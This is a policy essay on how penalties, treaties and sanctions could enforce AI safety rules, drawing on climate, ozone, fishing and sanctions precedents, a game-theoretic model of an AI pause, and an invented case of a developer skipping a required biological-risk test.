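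Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China stop the development of superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. The institute argues that such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

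The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would try diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then act in other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, includes military force among the measures that might be necessary in extreme cases.

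The ban, like any uniform limit, would not reward care. The sanctions would follow a breach, but they would fall on states. They would be most convincing against a small country that depends on imported chips. The United States and China could be sanctioned only by each other, so the treaty would ultimately depend on both preferring to comply. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

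### Why Kyoto's penalty did not bind

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a penalty similar to a compute cut. The treaty limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had 1.3 times the excess deducted from its limit for the next period, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime. Over five years, the extra 30% amounts to interest of about 5.4% a year, which removes much of the gain from delay but punishes a country very little.

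Countries could also easily escape the penalty. Each had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so a country that owed 130 million tonnes could hold out for a limit looser by the same amount, or refuse any limit. The treaty required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and members never adopted one. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its environment minister estimated that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took no limit for the second period, and the United States had never ratified it.

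Most countries that stayed bound by their emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol met them, some by buying allowances. Allowances were plentiful because heavy industry in eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990, so this was a weak test of the treaty's penalties.

The EU uses a similar multiplier when it deducts overfishing from a state's fishing quota, but a state can escape the deduction only by leaving the Union. An AI treaty that deducted excess compute from a country's next allowance would need to fix allowances many years ahead.

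### Trade limits in the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. By 2009 every UN member state had joined, so the restrictions applied to almost no one.

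The trade limits probably helped, especially with exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. But governments had other reasons to join. China and India held out until members had agreed to create a fund that paid for developing countries' costs. American officials calculated that phasing out CFCs would pay for itself many times over even if the United States acted alone. Trager and colleagues note that American industry is thought to have backed the treaty partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. Penalised AI developers might support a treaty for the same reason, but governments disagree far more about the danger of AI than they did about the ozone layer.

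The Protocol also shows a limit of trade bans. Its members considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell those products from others. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would mostly face the same problem, since a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car. A ban on direct access to the model would be easier to apply.

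Some countries or companies will still cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and a later study traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the reports. The breach took about five years to discover, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. Secret AI training would be harder to detect because it leaves no comparable trace.

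### Yellow and red cards for fishing nations

The EU's fishing cards are the closest working example of market access that depends on how well a foreign government enforces its own rules. Since 2010 the European Commission has been able to give a "yellow card" to a country that fails to control illegal fishing by its vessels. If the country doesn't improve, it gets a "red card" and the EU bans imports of fish caught by its fleet.

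The Commission issued its first eight yellow cards in November 2012. Their outcomes were:

| Outcome | Countries |
|---|---|
| Cleared in 2014 without an import ban | Fiji, Panama, Togo, Vanuatu |
| Cleared between 2014 and 2016, after a ban | Belize, Sri Lanka, Guinea |
| Banned, and never cleared in the following decade | Cambodia |

Half of the countries satisfied the European Commission while the ban was only a threat, and three more did so after losing access to the EU market. Cambodia sold very little fish to the EU and had little to lose. The threat also worked on larger exporters such as Thailand, which received a yellow card in April 2015, rewrote its fisheries law that year and got the card lifted in January 2019.

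These results are better evidence of new laws than of less illegal fishing, because the Commission clears a country on the basis of its legislation, inspections and vessel tracking. Reform does not always last, and Panama received a second yellow card in 2019. By October 2025 Vietnam had been under its first yellow card for eight years without reforming enough to have it lifted or losing access to the EU market, which suggests that the deadline is not strictly enforced. By the end of 2025 the EU had never given a card to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. A certification scheme for AI would face its hardest decisions over countries with a similarly large role in AI.

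### Do economic sanctions work?

The most cited study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. The 1990 edition counted 40 of its 115 cases, about 34%, as at least partial successes. In the third edition (2007), sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sanctioning country wanted a small policy change, and about 30% when it wanted a major one.

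In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes counted by Hufbauer and colleagues and accepted five, about 4% of all the cases in their study. He attributed 18 to the use or threat of military force, found no real concession in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes and considered three impossible to judge. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve a major political goal without force, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they had contributed to a result. Pape's test is the right one for a demand that a country abandon superintelligence. A demand that it license AI developers is closer to a trade dispute, where Pape did not deny that economic pressure works.

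Newer datasets are larger. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers more than 700 cases since 1950, success rates rose until about 1995 and then fell. The TIES dataset covers about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that the sender never carried out.

Those threats matter because a government that expects to lose more from sanctions than from giving in tends to give in before they begin, so the sanctions that take effect are mostly against stubborn targets. Daniel Drezner tested this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), using disputes over trade and regulation. Many ended at the threat stage, and those produced significantly larger concessions than the cases that went on to sanctions. The fishing cards show a similar pattern. The low success rate of imposed sanctions therefore understates how well the threat of them can work, although researchers can only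 count threats made openly.

The general record of treaties is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the best 82. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature with the potential to make other treaties more effective. Trager and colleagues cite this review as evidence that agreements with a trade component work better. That stretches the finding, which concerns treaties about trade and provides little evidence about environmental or safety treaties that use trade penalties.

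### How long could a pause hold?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* concerns an agreement between two leading AI powers, neither of which can be forced to comply by a larger coalition. Both stop capability research and continue safety research. Each would like the other to keep its promise while it secretly advances. Gan assigns each country these values, on an arbitrary scale:

| What happens | Value to a country |
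|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ findings a month and costs each country $27m$. If there are $w$ months in which a response would still help, the chance of finding out in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$. The other country then restarts its own programme, and both end up racing. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if

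$$2.5 \geq (1 - e^{-mw}) \times 1.0 + e^{-mw} \times 3.2,$$

which simplifies to $mw \geq 0.383$. At that point the chance of catching a cheat in time is only about 32%. This is enough because a cheat that fails falls from 2.5 to 1.0, while one that succeeds gains only 0.7. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would get away with it 68% of the time.

Countries will also reject the agreement if monitoring costs them more than they gain from it. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so the monitoring cost, $27m$, can be at most 1.5. For both conditions to hold, the response window $w$ must be at least 6.89 months.

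That window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up with the paused leader sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. From month 18.9, the catch-up time is below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the two countries gain from the agreement.

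Changing one assumption at a time moves that date considerably:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
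| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The AI Futures Project imagines a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the 18.9-month window. An agreement could last longer if it also limited the growth of compute, since that growth shrinks the window. Such a limit would leave ordinary customers short of chips.

The only punishment in Gan's game is the return to racing. If, for illustration, a country caught in time also suffered sanctions worth 0.5 on the same scale, the necessary window would shrink to 5.4 months and the agreement could hold until about month 25.7. Sanctions worth 1.0, as much as the whole value of a race, would extend the agreement to about month 30.6. This assumes that sanctions cost nothing to impose, but it suggests that they could prolong an agreement between rivals by months, even if they could never force rivals to make one.

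The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan says no evidence guides the main national values, and assumes that a secret advance by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive. The game also treats being overtaken as the loss that matters. In the underlying scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the leader. The leader would still finish first after restarting, so cheating would achieve little if only the finish mattered.

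The risks in the game are lower than those in Gan's own scenario, where racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to race would not be believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing would be low enough for the threat to be believable. The agreement could then hold, but only until month 10.4.

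### Could governments lose the ability to act?

*The Closing Window* argues that an agreement that looks too burdensome today may be impossible later. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI and sorts them into four groups: chips could spread beyond the reach of inspectors, limits on the size of training runs could stop working, somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics could become less favourable to restraint.

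Barnett considers five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model. A government cannot make researchers forget a method, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. Weak enforcement is one of the four developments that Barnett calls reversible, since leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably be willing to punish other countries too.

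Better algorithms would weaken an international limit on compute just as they weaken a domestic one, and perhaps quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ calculations to train today would take $10^{24}$ in a little over four years. At the fastest rate, the same drop would happen in less than 14 months. A country cut off from new chips could then match today's most capable models with a small stock of old ones. AI systems that automate research could make algorithms improve even faster.

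Nobody knows when any of these changes would become decisive, so Barnett recommends cheap preparations now, none of which would halt AI development. Governments would track existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, and fund research into monitoring. The United States and China could start by exchanging the locations of their large data centres.

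The argument is strongest for a worldwide ban, which a few thousand hidden chips could defeat. Barnett says the same preparations matter less to governments that rely on legal liability or on reports from companies. Even if chips had spread too widely for a ban to work, a regulator could still punish a company for not keeping test records.

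## Would a government carry out the threat?

Governments restrict leading AI developers when they are alarmed enough, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. It is much less certain that they would impose a severe penalty months after a developer broke a safety rule, with customers complaining. A developer that expects officials to back down will take the penalty less seriously, however large it is.

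### Why a threat can be too big to believe

Punishing a developer cannot undo a breach. A penalty does immediate harm, such as angering the developer's customers and weakening domestic industry, while its main benefit is that other developers will take the next threat seriously. Officials therefore have a reason to threaten a severe penalty and then not impose it. Let $C$ be the harm to the government from imposing the penalty and $R$ the value of its reputation for keeping its word. A government that weighs only these two will punish when $R > C$. Since $C$ rises with the severity of the penalty, a well-informed developer will not believe threats beyond a certain severity.

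The expected penalty therefore depends on the chance that the regulator proves the breach ($q$), the chance that officials then act ($a$) and the size of the loss ($F$):

$$q \times a \times F.$$

Suppose officials would carry out a threatened 50% compute cut in one proven case out of twenty, but a threatened 10% cut in nine out of ten. On average, a proven offender would lose 2.5% of its compute under the larger threat and 9% under the smaller one, so the smaller threat deters better.

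But a small penalty may not decide who wins a race. In the earlier two-developer example with a 20% risk of disaster, a penalty that was certain to follow a breach deterred only if it removed more than 37.5% of the offender's chance of winning. If the penalty removed the offender's whole chance of winning, and the regulator proved 60% of breaches, officials would have to impose it in more than 62.5% of proven cases to deter. A government may be unwilling to impose any penalty large enough to deter.

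### Customers who depend on the models

A large cut in total compute would interrupt service for customers who did nothing wrong, including governments. President Trump gave some federal agencies up to six months to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Federal Reserve loosened Wells Fargo's asset cap when the cap limited the bank's emergency lending.

Regulators have nevertheless made believable threats against essential services. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, describe how the American nuclear industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after a near meltdown. Some plants ignored its advice and pressure, and after five frustrating years the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair credit that power with the scheme's eventual success.

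An electricity grid can replace one power plant more easily than customers can replace one of a handful of frontier developers. So an AI regulator would do better to choose a penalty that customers hardly notice, such as a limit on capability research or a delay to the next model, because officials would then have less reason to give in.

### Helping a rival country

President Trump has made American dominance in AI a hallmark of his policy, according to Bloomberg. Any American developer facing a penalty would argue that the penalty helps China, and the argument is partly right. By the estimate given earlier, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped. At Anthropic's 2025 growth rate, a 50% compute cut would set a developer back nearly five months, which is most of that lead.

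However, if a penalty sets the leading American developer back five months and a careful American rival was one month behind, the rival takes over and the country's lead shrinks by only one month. The argument is therefore weak while several American developers are close together. It would be much stronger if one developer were far ahead, and officials would then find it hardest to punish the company whose mistakes could do the most damage.

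The June order also shows that an American government will sometimes hold back an American developer despite the drawbacks. But officials believed they were preventing an immediate danger, and without that fear they may not punish a paperwork breach from months earlier.

### Retaliation over European fines

The European Union has a different problem, because most of the developers it might punish are American. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) reports that €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside Google's app store.

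The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the United States answer unfair trade practices with tariffs. He wrote that the EU would pay "a very big price" and that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Three days earlier, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that members of Congress were urging him to do so. *Trump droht der EU mit weiteren Zöllen* (Bade) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fines endangered the 2025 trade deal but signalled that he would negotiate if the EU lifted them.

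Trump's threat of tariffs over the EU's Google fine was less certain to be carried out, and would take longer, than it sounded. Mason, in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*, notes that Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others, and that a new investigation would take months. In August the trade representative's office still had not formally opened one, according to Insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς*. Brussels used talks to gain time. In November the United States proposed new tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but for a different reason, excess manufacturing capacity, as National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports. The proposal allows for a 20% rate if consultations with the EU go badly.

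The threat of retaliation may weaken penalties more before the Commission decides on them than afterwards. In July, *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026) reported that the Commission had delayed announcing a penalty against Google out of regard for Trump. The Financial Times found that, over 18 months, tariff threats had affected how the Commission handled cases against American companies and divided its officials over how firmly to apply the rules, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. One official told the newspaper that they avoided needless provocation. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure stopped it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be right, since the Commission can open a case and still soften or postpone the penalty.

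The record of EU fines fits that reading, but it also fits other explanations. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has found preliminary breaches in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Chinese online shops AliExpress and Temu were fined €550 million and €200 million, and X, the only American company, was fined €120 million. Three fines cannot establish favouritism or fear, because many cases are still open and the breaches differed. The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

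The Commission's fines under the Digital Markets Act total €1.6 billion, less than the €4.1 billion of a single fine on Google in 2018. 24 Chasa's *Брюксел променя подхода си за регулиране на големите технологични компании*, drawing on Politico, describes a shift towards "specification decisions", technical orders that tell a company how to comply without finding a breach or imposing a fine. In July, one of these orders required Google to share search data with competitors. Such an order may change a company's conduct with less political controversy, but it gives other companies little reason to comply before they receive one.

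A forced withdrawal of an American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine, since it could cost the company far more. Still, by December the Commission was reportedly planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, despite the risk of worse relations with Washington. In a July letter, researchers and campaigners had urged it to use its new powers, arguing that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Four months passed without a fine. Limited staffing, as well as caution, may explain the delay, since the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance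 and 38 on AI safety.

American regulators would not face this kind of retaliation for punishing American developers. The US government is therefore best placed to carry out a severe threat, but doing so would hurt its own industry.

### Fewer developers, weaker threats

A penalty can make the market more concentrated. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. The table applies this index to the compute that Epoch AI estimated for five American developers at the end of 2025. It assumes that developers that aren't penalised neither gain nor lose chips.

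| What the regulator does | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,219 |
| Halves the compute of OpenAI, the largest | 2,191 |
| Halves Anthropic's compute | 2,375 |
| Shuts Anthropic down | 2,837 |

The table measures compute rather than market share and leaves out Chinese and smaller developers, but it shows that concentration depends on which developer is penalised and that a temporary cut does much less damage than a closure. Halving the largest developer's compute even makes the market slightly less concentrated. Concentration would rise further if the offender's chips went to the remaining large developers, so a regulator could offer the chips to smaller companies and academic researchers first.

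Market concentration also affects whether officials would carry out their next threat. A government can suspend one of five developers and tell customers to use the other four, but suspending one of two would leave customers with a single supplier. Officials would be reluctant to do that, and both companies would know it.

### Courts and grudges

A developer may hope that a court will cancel the penalty. American courts reached opposite conclusions about the two legal bases for the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. According to Punto Informatico, the European Commission's claim that its rules cover a model that escapes during testing could lead to the first court battles over the AI Act.

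Penalties can survive such challenges. The EU's highest court upheld the €4.1 billion fine on Google in 2026, but that was eight years after it was imposed. A frontier developer's lead is unlikely to last nearly that long, so a penalty that takes effect only after the last appeal would deter hardly any developers in a race.

A court defeat may not stop a determined government either. After the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, the administration began rebuilding them under Section 301. A regulator can avoid having to rebuild its penalties by starting with a law that specifies the breach and the penalty.

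The opposite worry is that officials will be too eager to punish companies they dislike. This is a practical concern, since Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Such abuse also weakens deterrence. Suppose a neutral regulator would punish 60% of careless developers and mistakenly punish 5% of careful ones. Being careful then cuts a developer's risk by 55 percentage points. If officials have favourites, a friendly company might face a 10% risk when careless and none when careful, while a disliked company might face a 90% risk when careless and 60% when careful. Being careful then cuts the friendly company's risk by only 10 points and the disliked company's by 30, so both have less reason to be careful than they would under the neutral regulator.

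### Starting with small penalties

One answer to the problem of threats that aren't credible is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary suspension of the company's licence. At the top, it takes the licence away permanently. A company that starts to comply moves back down.

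Ayres and Braithwaite had seen regulators whose only sanction was drastic, such as taking a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would accept its use only in extraordinary cases, so companies ignored the threat the rest of the time. Intermediate steps give the regulator a response it is willing to use for every breach. Companies also have less reason to stall, because the penalty grows each time they refuse. By the time the regulator imposes its most severe sanction, it has a record of warnings that makes the sanction look fair to a judge or a minister.

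Another reason to start gently is that most companies may not need much force. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would probably comply if they saw that evaders faced a credible threat. That is one official's estimate about wartime shopkeepers and manufacturers, and nobody knows the shares among AI developers.

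The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them and relied on persuasion. It could not measure whether these regulators got better results than the others. In *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite later describes the lower steps as a presumption, which suggests that a regulator may sometimes skip them.

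Gunningham and Sinclair say gradual escalation is the wrong approach when there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, or when the regulator has only one chance to influence what a company does. A race between frontier AI developers could involve both situations, since a developer might need to break the rules only once to win or to cause a disaster.

Even without a disaster, climbing the pyramid takes time. A regulator that waited two months between each of the six steps would reach the top after ten months, when a developer whose compute grew as fast as Anthropic's did in 2025 would have four times as much. A company that knows its first offence will bring only a warning can also break the rules once without further penalty.

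The remedy is for the regulator to start higher on the pyramid when the breach is more serious. A late report might lead to a warning and then a fine. The penalty for releasing a frontier model without a required test might start with a limit on research, and the penalty for lying about the test might start higher still. If a model poses an immediate danger, the regulator should be able to stop its use at once, without deciding who was at fault. Keeping that emergency power separate from penalties lets officials act quickly without rushing the decision on a penalty.

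### What a believable penalty would need

Developers should be able to predict the penalty from the law. The trigger should be a breach that the regulator can prove from records, such as releasing a model without filing the results of a required test. The law should also name the starting penalty. These rules limit what officials can do to a company they dislike, and let everyone see when a penalty is more lenient than the published scale.

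The penalty should grow with the gain from the breach. If a breach saves six weeks and has a 50% chance of being punished, the penalty needs to be more than 12 weeks under Becker's formula. A scale based on time is easier to defend than a fixed percentage, because a government can use it to explain why one breach deserves a larger cut than another.

How the penalty ends affects both politics and incentives. A fixed term is predictable and prevents officials from prolonging the penalty out of spite, but the company can wait it out. Requiring the company to meet a condition first, as with Wells Fargo and Boeing, gives it a reason to fix what went wrong, but a vague condition can keep the penalty in place for years. Combining the two would work better, with a fixed term that is extended only if the company has failed a specific check, such as producing complete test records. Any extension should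 need a new decision, so that the penalty doesn't continue by default.

The compute limit should apply to capability research, with a fixed minimum of compute reserved for safety work, to protect existing customers and safety research. The government would then have less reason to avoid imposing the penalty, but it would need to do more inspection.

An independent panel should decide whether there was a breach and how large the penalty should be. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, signed the trade deal with Trump and also leads the institution that fines American companies, so she has a reason to hesitate that a panel would not have. But independence is hard to guarantee. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law limiting the grounds for dismissal. American judges are harder to remove, so a special court might be safer than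 a commission.

Either body could become too close to the industry it judges. Braithwaite argues that regulation will be captured by money unless some third party takes part. Safety researchers and customer groups could fill that role if they had the right to see the evidence, with trade secrets removed, and to appeal a decision not to punish.

Appeals should be decided quickly, perhaps within 90 days, and the penalty should normally stay in force in the meantime. A court could suspend it if the developer had a strong case and would suffer serious harm. Keeping the penalty in force risks injustice, because a developer cannot recover time lost under a mistaken order. Public compensation would help and would make the regulator more careful, though it might also make a timid regulator less willing to act.

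### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Norwick has to test whether a new model helps people make biological weapons and file the transcripts and computer logs before release. It skips the test and gains six weeks on its competitors. Under the law, the starting penalty is slightly more than 12 weeks of lost progress, because half of such breaches are assumed to lead to a penalty. The loss is spread over a year and applies to capability research.

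1. On day 0, Norwick releases the model with a summary saying that it passed. It files no logs.
2. On day 10, the regulator asks for the missing records and gives Norwick 14 days.
3. On day 24, Norwick has produced nothing. The law treats missing records as a missing test, so the regulator takes the model off sale until Norwick has run it. Customers go back to the previous model.
4. On day 60, an independent panel hears both sides and finds a breach.
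5. On day 66, Norwick completes the test. The model passes and returns to the market, but the penalty continues.
6. By day 150, a court rules on Norwick's appeal.

To lose 12 weeks of progress in a year, Norwick has to work at about 77% of its normal speed. If speed follows the square root of compute, as in the earlier models, this takes a 41% cut in research compute. If Norwick uses half of its compute for capability research, the cut covers about a fifth of its total compute. Norwick may use that fifth to serve customers or do more safety research. The panel measures the cut against the average growth of Norwick's competitors.

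Whether this would have deterred Norwick depends on how likely it was to receive the full penalty. Suppose the records rule lets the regulator prove 80% of skipped tests, and the panel imposes the full penalty in 90% of those cases. By skipping the test, Norwick would gain six weeks but lose an average of 8.6, so it runs the test. If political pressure means that only half of proven cases lead to the full penalty, the expected loss falls to 4.8 weeks and Norwick is better off skipping it.

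The penalty can also come too late. At 77% of normal speed, Norwick needs 26 weeks to lose the six weeks it gained, so it stays ahead of where it should have been until about eight months after the release. If a race with rivals ends before then, Norwick wins anyway. Imposing the 12-week delay over six months would end its advantage about three months earlier, but would require a 71% cut in research compute, which a government might be less willing to order.

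Norwick could keep some of its speed by labelling capability experiments as safety research, unless inspectors read its code. It might persuade a minister that it is essential to national defence, and the government might then ask the legislature to exempt it. If Norwick were American and the panel European, the US government might threaten tariffs before the hearing. A judge might suspend the order during the appeal, and a three-month suspension would delay the loss of Norwick's advantage by about three months.

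The panel has no remedy for what happened in the first 24 days. The model turned out to be harmless, but Norwick did not know that, and a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon would have been on sale for just as long. A later cut in compute could not take that knowledge back from a customer who had already used the model. For a test this important, it would be safer for the regulator to check the records before release and reserve the penalty for a developer that forged them.
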